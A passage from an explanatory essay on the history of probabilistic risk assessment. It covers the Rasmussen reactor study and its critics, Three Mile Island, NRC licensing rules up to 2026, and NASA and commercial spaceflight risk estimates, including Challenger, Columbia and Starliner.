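| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest accident considered | 1 in 1 billion |

On these figures, only about 1 core melt in 5,000 would kill 1,000 or more people within a short time. The largest estimated death toll was almost the same as Brookhaven's in 1957, but it now came with a probability.

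Most readers knew the study through its twelve-page executive summary, which compared reactors with more familiar dangers. According to the summary, a group of 100 reactors had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking an American population center and killing as many. Earthquakes killed that many people about once in 50 years, and hurricanes about once in 25.

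A footnote explained that the comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident. It left out later cancer deaths because the team had no matching figures for other kinds of disaster. That was a fair reason to leave them off a chart, but the omission was large. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, reports that the worst accident in the study would cause about 45,000 fatal cancers over the following decades, compared with 3,300 early deaths. Meteorites do not cause cancer, so the reassuring match held only for the early deaths, which were the smaller part of the harm. The meteorite figure was also a calculation, since no such strike had ever happened.

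Rasmussen's team declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable and wrote that a broader segment of society should decide. They conceded that they could not prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the true frequency of core melts might be between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

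### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's numbers and the way the executive summary presented them. In 1977 the NRC asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead an outside review. His group of seven included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and people from the nuclear industry and government laboratories. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more, but they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low.

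The reviewers were sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", according to an NRC paper on the review. The causes included thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and some dubious statistics. The study's staff had also ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft, and their report was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. This last complaint matters for any long risk assessment, because even ninety letters of comment are a weak safeguard if their writers cannot trace how the numbers were calculated.

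Lewis summarized the main finding in a television interview, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said the group had no reason to believe that Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but that Rasmussen had greatly understated the uncertainty. He added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had already sponsored its own reviews. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written at the contractor Science Applications, agreed with Lewis's group on most points, including that the study's error bars were too narrow, which it estimated at a factor of 13. It disagreed about the direction of the error, concluding that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high and at most 4 times too low. Applied to the core-melt figure, those factors would give a best estimate of 1 in 240,000 and a worst case of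 about 1 in 5,000. The review defended an estimate that favoured the industry funding it, though that alone does not make it wrong.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The commissioners did not reject the method, but staff who had been using it became wary of relying on it.

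### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. Readings from other instruments led the operators to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactive material escaped.

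Rasmussen's team had foreseen much of this. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team had found that small leaks, ordinary shutdowns and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had urged the NRC to take notice of this finding. The accident fitted the study's conclusions so well that people who had recently distrusted it started to read it again.

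The accident at Three Mile Island also exposed gaps in the study. The team had analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent all the others. Three Mile Island's reactor came from a different manufacturer and reacted faster to a loss of feedwater. The fault trees covered operators who forgot to do something, but they dealt poorly with operators who misunderstood an accident and switched off working equipment. The team had also expected most core melts to cause less than $1 million in damage beyond the plant, but insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, mostly because people had to leave home or lost business.

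Operating records could have provided a warning that no fault tree provided. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the valve in time. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about the incident.

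PRA recovered quickly after the accident. In the 1980s the NRC adopted numerical safety goals and asked the owners of every American plant to search their own plants for weaknesses. It also commissioned a successor to WASH-1400, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. NUREG-1150 reported that analysts had since learned of failures that Rasmussen's team had not properly recognised, including worn pump seals that leak when their cooling stops, and hidden links between systems. They had also found new ways to rescue a plant partway through an accident. The report advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because events that nobody had considered could easily matter more than the ones in the model. Engineers in other industries adopted the method, and more recently researchers have proposed it for AI.

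### Comparing predictions with the record

Commercial reactors have now run long enough to allow a rough check of the study's estimate. The United States had almost 4,000 years of reactor operating experience by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Three Mile Island is the only large commercial plant there to have had a core melt. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the expected number of melts in that time would be 0.2, and the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The record is a little worse than the study predicted but does not refute it, because a single melt in that time fits any rate from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 160,000 reasonably well.

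Worldwide, reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The cores of five large commercial reactors have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is 1 melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the WASH-1400 estimate of 1 in 20,000. Because a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, they can also be counted as one accident, which gives a rate of about 1 in 7,000. If the WASH-1400 estimate were correct, the chance of three or more accidents over this period would be about 8%. Including smaller partial melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rate.

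People who defend the low predictions for new reactors object to using this count. They argue that Chernobyl's design could become unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment, so its failure is weak evidence about American plants. Owners also changed their equipment and training after each accident, so a count that includes the early years overstates today's risk. Rasmussen's team made a similar argument in 1975, when they refused to multiply their figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000. They wrote that later plants would be safer, just as later cars and aircraft had been.

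Critics point out that the historical record includes the causes that analysts leave out. Fukushima's owner had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, but the one that came was about 14 metres high. The tsunami flooded the backup generators together, a common-cause failure of the kind that Rasmussen's appendix dealt with. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that American plants' risk assessments gave too little weight to ageing equipment and to the failure of the steel vessel around the core, and assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed.

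The count of past accidents is a poor estimate of how often a new reactor design will melt down, since the new design shares few parts with Chernobyl. It is better evidence of how reliable the analysts' predictions are. In all three accidents, something happened that analysts had left out or thought too unlikely to matter, and they could make the same mistake with a new design. This is a reason to distrust a very low prediction, but it is not enough to work out the correct number.

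### What the vendors of new reactors have to show

A company that wants to sell a new reactor in the United States can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify the design before anyone orders one. Under Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1989, the company's application must describe a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of that specific design and give the results. The company keeps the full model, and NRC staff inspect it. An operator that builds the reactor must then complete a PRA of the actual plant before loading fuel, and update it as the plant ages.

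The NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, provide a benchmark for the results. An average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million per year. Another goal limits the cancer risk within ten miles to 0.1% of the risk from other causes. Because those risks are hard to calculate, the NRC generally uses simpler measures. A new reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage (overheating severe enough to harm the fuel) and less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of a large release of radioactive material. These are goals, not legal limits. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), such measures could inform a licensing decision before the newest rules but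 were not formally required.

Vendors have claimed to meet the core-damage goal by enormous margins. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000, a large reactor, would suffer core damage about once in 2 million reactor-years. NuScale estimated about once in 3 billion years for one of its small reactor modules at full power, counting only accidents that begin inside the plant. Both designs rely on passive cooling, in which gravity and natural circulation move the water without pumps. Removing pumps also removes pump failures from the fault tree, which lowers the estimate, and a larger share of the real risk then comes from causes that the tree does not contain.

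NRC staff question the vendor about the data and assumptions behind such a figure. For some newer designs, an NRC guide also endorses an industry standard for PRAs and for having other specialists review them. For passive plants such as the AP1000, the staff asked whether the design would still meet the goals if the ordinary pumps and generators, which the vendor had counted as backups, contributed nothing. This is a good test because it shows how much of the claimed safety depends on equipment that doesn't have to meet the strictest standards. The NRC certified the AP1000 in January 2006 and a revised version in 2011.

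Outside experts identified a new danger late in the review of NuScale's reactor. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, became concerned about boron, which NuScale dissolves in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. During some accidents, water would boil and condense again without its boron. If a slug of this boron-free water then entered the core, the reaction might restart. NuScale added holes to a structure inside the reactor to keep the water mixed, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023.

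Operating experience can't test either vendor's figure. The six AP1000s running in China and Georgia have about 40 reactor-years between them with no core damage, which is fairly good evidence only that the rate is below 1 in 13 per reactor-year. No NuScale plant has operated. NuScale's figure is also about 30,000 times lower than the level at which NUREG-1150 advised caution. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that NuScale's analysts missed a route to core damage that would occur once in 100,000 years, that possibility alone would contribute 1 in 100 million per year, over 30 times the published figure. Figures this low are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

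### Part 53 and the proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that companies may use instead of the older ones. Congress had asked for rules that would suit reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt as well as by water. The new rules, published as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April.

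Part 53 gives risk analysis a larger role but is less strict about its form. *Analysis requirements*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), requires an applicant to perform a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination of them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had asked for this change, urging the NRC to drop its proposed requirement for a PRA covering all hazards and allow a wider range of methods, as the 2024 ADVANCE Act had encouraged. A developer of a very small reactor may well be able to show, without modeling thousands of accident sequences, that its worst accident would be mild. But the Breakthrough Institute, which also supports nuclear power, warns in *Part 53* that the rule does not fully define how the NRC will judge the alternatives. Applicants who use them therefore have to propose a standard as well as meet it. A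 separate NRC rule makes it easier for companies to rely on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors, so some of the evidence may come from a review by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a larger revision, with changes to Part 52, Part 53 and the older rules for existing plants. It followed an order from President Trump that safety assessments should concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC expected the changes to save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

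Under the accompanying draft guidance, applicants would sort possible mishaps by how often they are expected to begin. Mishaps expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would get the traditional cautious analysis, while applicants could use realistic assumptions for those expected between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000,000 reactor-years. They could ignore anything rarer unless another rule required them to consider it. Plant owners could also use PRA results to justify changing their equipment without prior approval, if each change added less than 1 in 2 million per year to the core-damage frequency and the total stayed under 1 in 10,000 per year. For an AP1000, one such change could nearly double the core-damage frequency that Westinghouse claimed for the whole reactor.

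In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the plan overall but warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses and that the speed of the work could leave contradictions in the rules. The committee suggested limits on the consequences of accidents as well as their frequency. It also noted that existing safeguards are based on experience with large water-cooled reactors, so they may not be enough for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history.

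The cutoff at 1 in 1,000,000 makes sense for a single mishap that the plant's safeguards could handle. It is harder to defend for rare events that would destroy the safeguards, such as an extreme earthquake. If there were twenty such events, each occurring once in 2 million years, together they would damage a core once in 100,000 years. Each would fall below the cutoff, but their combined frequency would be about 20 times the AP1000's entire claimed risk.

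## The Space Shuttle and private spacecraft

The American space agency NASA had helped to develop the methods that Rasmussen's team applied to reactors, but it did not use them to estimate the overall risk of its Space Shuttle. The Shuttle was a reusable winged spacecraft that took off with two solid-fuel boosters and an external tank of liquid fuel. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger, in January 1986, and Columbia, in February 2003, were each lost with all seven people on board. Before the first accident, estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000.

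### Why NASA stopped calculating

NASA calculated the risk of the Apollo Moon missions in the 1960s. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that the estimated chance of success was "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it", so the details may have changed in the retelling. But Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told Congress in 1986 that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

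The estimate was too pessimistic. Apollo crews set out to land on the Moon seven times, landed six times and always came home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the odds against at least six landings in seven attempts would have been about 10 million to 1. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, trace the error to the analysts' use of cautious failure rates for the subsystems instead of average ones. If a spacecraft has 1,000 vital parts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, about 1 mission in 100 will fail. If an analyst cautiously uses 1 in 1,000 for every part, the predicted failure rate rises to 63%.

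NASA replaced numerical risk estimates with failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers recorded how each component could fail and what would happen if it did. They labelled a component "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and "1R" if its one backup would also have to fail. A Critical Items List held the dangerous components that they could not design out.

The list was useful for finding weak points, but it did not show which ones were likely to fail. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that a Criticality 1 part that rarely breaks can be less dangerous than several parallel parts that break often, especially if they tend to break together. The list was also very long, with 2,369 items before the Challenger accident and 4,686 after the review that followed.

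The belief that careful design had dealt with the risk also affected the Shuttle's layout. The first four flights had two-man crews with ejection seats. NASA considered escape systems for the larger crews that followed but rejected them as costly, complex and of limited use. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had instead adopted the philosophy that the reliability of the first two minutes of flight "must be assured". Jones argues that dropping risk analysis was the fundamental cause of the accident, because it let designers remove the means of escape and put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them. That may go too far, since NASA was struggling to keep the Shuttle funded and might have made the same choices even with a good risk estimate.

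### The estimates made for plutonium

NASA still had to make some numerical estimates of risk. It planned to launch two probes from Shuttles in 1986, Galileo to Jupiter and Ulysses towards the Sun, both carrying generators powered by the heat of decaying plutonium. The White House had to approve any such launch and wanted to know the odds of a nuclear accident, which required an estimate of how often a Shuttle would explode. Analysts thought the most likely cause of an explosion was the solid-fuel boosters, which cannot be shut down once lit.

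An early study for NASA found that solid rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. According to Jones, NASA replaced that record with an assumed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even as low as 1 in 10,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the same range for the Shuttle analysis by Wiggins, a Californian engineering firm.

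The Air Force was unconvinced by the optimistic estimates. A report that Teledyne Energy Systems wrote for it used the records of Air Force, Navy and NASA solid rockets, and found that the estimates had "no quantitative justification at all", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass Rep Demands Explanation on Booster*. The report suggested a booster failure rate of around 1 in 100. Robert Weatherwax, a risk analyst who reviewed the Shuttle estimates for the Air Force in 1983, estimated the risk at 1 in 35 per flight. A Shuttle had two boosters, so even if they caused all of that risk, each would fail about once in 70 flights.

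A third group, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, advised the White House. Its analysts started from 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches and put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. At that rate only about two of the earlier rockets would have failed, so the panel must already have assumed that the Shuttle's boosters were much better. NASA wanted an estimate of 1 in 100,000. Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member of the panel, told Congress that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" that far. The panel and NASA were apparently still arguing when Challenger exploded.

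NASA had very little evidence for its figure of 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA made its analysts treat the opinions of its own experts as data, and that these experts gave 1 in 100,000 for a booster failure without any formal analysis. Silveira described the figure as a "design objective" that NASA reached by engineering judgement, which means it was a target the engineers may not have met. NASA nevertheless relied on the Shuttle's supposed reliability in its draft environmental statement for Galileo, which said the risk of scattering plutonium "should be small due to the high reliability" of the Shuttle's design, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights* reported.

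Silveira's objection to the historical record was reasonable, because many of the failures involved older rockets that carried no people, and engineers had since improved their designs and widened their safety margins. But it is hard to decide how much these improvements should lower the estimated risk. Lowering it from 1 in 40 to 1 in 100,000 assumes that the new boosters were 2,500 times more reliable than the old ones. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25, and made a far smaller adjustment for the improvements.

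| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | Design objective and engineering judgement |
| Wiggins | Loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Assumed booster reliability, with the historical record set aside |
| Nuclear safety panel | Booster failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1,903 earlier launches, with allowance for improvement |
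| Working engineers | Loss of a Shuttle | About 1 in 100 | Experience with the hardware |
| Weatherwax | Loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 35 | Earlier rockets' failures |

### Feynman's appendix

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on a cold morning, because a rubber seal in a booster joint let hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he asked why NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a Shuttle. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

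NASA could not confirm a risk that small by flying, because it would see only successes. But Feynman noted that a much larger risk would produce near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and NASA had already seen many. NASA officials also contradicted themselves by refusing to estimate the Shuttle's reliability from past rockets, then citing the past success of crewed flights as the reason they did not need to. A 1985 NASA document stated that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

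Managers had become overconfident about the seals, called O-rings. Hot gas had eroded them on several earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and since nobody understood why they did, nobody could predict how deep the next erosion would be.

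Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to earlier data. Some data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. The model did not cover gas blowing past a seal that was only slightly eroded.

Feynman then examined the three main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to see whether the problem went beyond the boosters. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in flight and on test stands, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen of these came in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so that meant one surprise in 500 engine flights, before counting the faults that engineers already knew about and had not fixed.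 Estimates from people who worked with the engines differed widely:

- An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 was reasonable.
- NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300.
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000.
- NASA's managers, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, claimed 1 in 100,000.

He found that standards had slowly loosened for the engines, as they had for the boosters. The original rule, borrowed from civil aviation, allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA eventually allowed turbine blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack.

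The Shuttle's flight software was the exception, because a separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. Feynman thought this testing system was of the highest quality, but managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

Feynman himself concluded that the risk was "of the order of a percent". This was only a rough judgement, because he had no model of the whole vehicle and got much of his information from informal interviews. He suggested that the managers gave their number either to reassure the people who funded NASA, or because they sincerely believed it and hardly communicated with their engineers. Either way, he wrote, it had encouraged ordinary citizens such as the teacher Christa McAuliffe, who died on Challenger, to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

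### Testing the estimates against 135 flights

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers estimated, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, so the first accident was already strong evidence against their estimate. The full record of two losses in 135 flights is much stronger evidence. Those flights form 9,045 possible pairs, and each pair would have had a 1 in 10 billion chance of both being lost, so the probability of two losses would have been about 9 in 10 million.

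If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles was about 39%. If it was 1 in 35, as Weatherwax estimated, the expected number of losses was nearly four, and the chance of two or fewer was about 26%. The record therefore does not show whether Weatherwax or the engineers were closer, but for practical purposes it rules out the managers' estimate. These calculations assume the same risk on every flight, although the risk varied.

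### The estimates after Challenger

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, told NASA in 1988 to start using numbers to decide which critical items to fix first. It also wanted analysts to write down the reasoning behind each probability, according to the National Academies. Many people at NASA resisted because they thought probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was too expensive and that probabilities based partly on judgement were too subjective to trust.

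Two trial studies helped to change their minds by showing that a small number of parts caused most of the risk and that NASA's lists had missed several important kinds of failure. One study examined the units that powered the Shuttle's hydraulics by burning a fuel called hydrazine. Adding another unit would provide another backup but also another place where hydrazine could leak and catch fire, so it would not necessarily make the Shuttle safer.

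Galileo still needed approval, and NASA had to pay for an independent study of the Shuttle's ascent. The study's median estimate of the chance of failure was 1 in 78. NASA launched Galileo anyway in October 1989, because the study also found that Galileo's plutonium would probably stay contained and that the danger to the public was low.

A study of the heat-resistant tiles on the Shuttle's underside, completed around the same time, came close to predicting the next disaster. It attributed about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk to the tiles, and most of that to 15% of them. It also warned that insulating foam could come off the external tank and hit the tiles. One NASA centre managed the tank and another the tiles, so neither was in a good position to notice the connection. In 2003 foam broke a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered through it when the Shuttle returned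 to Earth. That edge was made of carbon panels, not tiles, so the study had identified the cause of the damage but not the exact location.

NASA first attempted a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of whole Shuttle missions in 1995, and estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. The analysts lacked the money to include some components and outside hazards. Official estimates of the risk fell as successful flights accumulated. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA gave the risk as 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254. By the time Columbia was lost, a more thorough assessment had raised the estimate to 1 in 123.

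### What the first flights had really risked

As the Shuttle neared retirement, NASA's analysts used their latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, started with the Shuttle of 2011 and added back the faults that engineers had fixed over the years. This gave a 1 in 12 chance of catastrophe for the first flight. A newspaper account reproduced by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, which ended with Challenger. By these estimates, even the worried engineers of 1986 had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, and Weatherwax by a factor of three or four.

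The reconstruction's general pattern is more reliable than its exact odds, which may be somewhat too pessimistic. If those odds were right, the chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without losing a shuttle was only about 7%. NASA may have been that lucky, but the analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model, which could have led them to overestimate how likely those accidents were.

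Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and more foam came off, which raised the total risk by about 80%. NASA's official estimate of the risk was at its lowest around that time. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

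### Why component models miss early failures

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in 1986 would have underestimated the Shuttle's risk, but by far less than NASA's managers did. Benjamin and colleagues took the reconstructed risk and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed PRA just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the true risk. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

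A PRA adds up the ways known parts can fail. In both accidents, one part caused fatal damage to another in a way the designers had not intended. In one, a booster leak burned into the fuel tank, and in the other, foam from the tank broke the wing. Engineers will not discover such interactions by testing a booster or a wing on its own. Testing the complete vehicle under flight conditions hundreds of times costs too much, so the early flights become part of the testing. Cross and Vesely add in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that a typical PRA describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early faults.

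Other rockets also failed more often at first than their known risks would predict, to different degrees. The Soviet Union developed its Molniya and Soyuz rockets in a hurry, and their initial failure rate was about ten times the predicted rate. For the American Atlas, the ratio was about three. The Delta had hardly any excess failures, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor itself had failed in five of its first ten launches.

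Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights. The improvement comes from finding and fixing the cause of each failure, not from flying alone. The Shuttle flew 24 times with eroding seals without getting safer. The researchers recommend adding a margin for unknown risks to a new vehicle's probabilistic risk assessment. The size of the margin has to come from the history of other vehicles.

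### One in 270

After the Shuttle retired, NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to take astronauts to the International Space Station. This time it set a risk threshold in advance. The companies had to show that the chance of losing a crew was no higher than 1 in 270 for a mission of up to 210 days. At the end of the Shuttle program, the risk was about 1 in 90 on missions of about two weeks.

The calculated chance of catastrophe for SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, was 1 in 276 before its first flight with astronauts in 2020. For Boeing's capsule, Starliner, it was 1 in 295 before its first flight with astronauts in 2024. Much of this risk came from tiny meteoroids and space debris that could puncture a capsule during its months at the space station. NASA officials cautioned that the figures were very uncertain. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,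 found that NASA had no consistent way to decide whether a company had met the threshold.

SpaceX's figure is only about 2% better than the limit, a margin far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate. If the true risk were three to five times the calculated risk, as Benjamin and colleagues found for the Shuttle, it would be between 1 in 55 and 1 in 100 for both capsules. The factor could be smaller for the capsules, because each used a type of rocket that had already flown dozens of times. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) treated the rocket's reliability as improving with experience.

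The capsules themselves were new. In April 2019, six weeks after a successful uncrewed flight, a Crew Dragon exploded during a test on the ground. Liquid propellant had leaked into the wrong pipe and hit a titanium valve at high speed, setting the titanium on fire. SpaceX's engineers had not expected this, and they replaced the valves. Crew Dragon has since carried about 20 crews without losing one. That record is fairly good evidence that the risk of losing a crew is below about 1 in 7 per flight, but not that it is much lower.

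### Starliner's first crew

Starliner took off with its first two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters shut down as the spacecraft approached the station. For a time Wilmore could not fully control it. Flight controllers got four of the five thrusters working again, and Starliner docked.

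Engineers spent the summer firing a similar thruster in New Mexico. They found that heat could make a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but they could not be sure how the thrusters in space would behave during the return. Boeing argued that Starliner was safe enough to carry the astronauts. NASA's managers disagreed and brought it back empty in September. It landed safely, but that does not show the managers were wrong, because a capsule with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster would land safely nine times out of ten. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Crew Dragon the following March, after nine months on a mission planned to last about eight days.

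In February 2026 NASA published its investigation of Starliner's crewed flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, and poor leadership at NASA and Boeing. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's earlier flights without a crew, and engineers had proceeded without fully establishing why. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the decision-making troubled him more than the hardware. Feynman had made a similar complaint about the Shuttle's O-rings forty years earlier.

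One bad flight counts against an estimate of 1 in 295 but cannot disprove it, especially when the crew survived. If one in ten thruster failures this serious would kill the crew, a total risk of 1 in 295 means that such failures could happen on at most about 1 in 30 flights. The chance of one on the first crewed flight would then be about 3% or less. It is more likely that the calculation left out much of the danger.

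### The public under the flight path

The 1 in 270 threshold for NASA's astronauts applied only because NASA wrote it into its contracts, but the law limits the risk to people on the ground. A private company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch from the United States, and it must calculate the risk to the public before it can get one. Under the FAA's Part 450 rules, in force since 2021, the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000. Re-entry has its own limits of the same size.

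The company works out how the rocket might fail at each moment of its flight, where the pieces would land and how many people would be there. It then adds up the expected harm from all these failures. A new rocket with a 1 in 2 chance of failing can therefore still meet the limit, as long as a failure would injure or kill fewer than 0.0002 people on average. The company can achieve this by launching over the sea and destroying the rocket if it goes off course. If American companies launched 200 times a year, with every launch right at the limit, they would injure or kill about one member of the public every 50 years.

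The rules also specify which flight records a company must use to estimate the probability of failure. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the company must consider the results of other new rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. After the second flight, it must use the rocket's own record. A company therefore cannot replace a poor record with a design objective, as NASA did in the 1980s.

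Developers can still leave a kind of failure out of the calculation. When SpaceX first launched Starship, its largest rocket, in April 2023, the engines broke up the concrete launch pad and threw pieces of it far beyond the site. The rocket kept flying for about 40 seconds after it received the command to destroy itself. Nobody was hurt, partly because the authorities had cleared the area.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted in 2003 that the FAA's rules did not apply to launches in which the government was heavily involved. The Air Force routinely calculated the danger to the public from Shuttle launches, but had no similar arrangement with NASA for re-entry. Columbia broke up during re-entry and scattered debris over Texas and Louisiana, without injuring anyone on the ground.

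The FAA also calculates how much insurance a company must buy. The policy must cover damage to the public from any accident with at least about a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, up to a maximum of $500 million. The government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to a further limit, much as it did for nuclear plants under the Price-Anderson Act. The size of a launch policy depends on a calculated probability, which nobody had for reactors in 1957.

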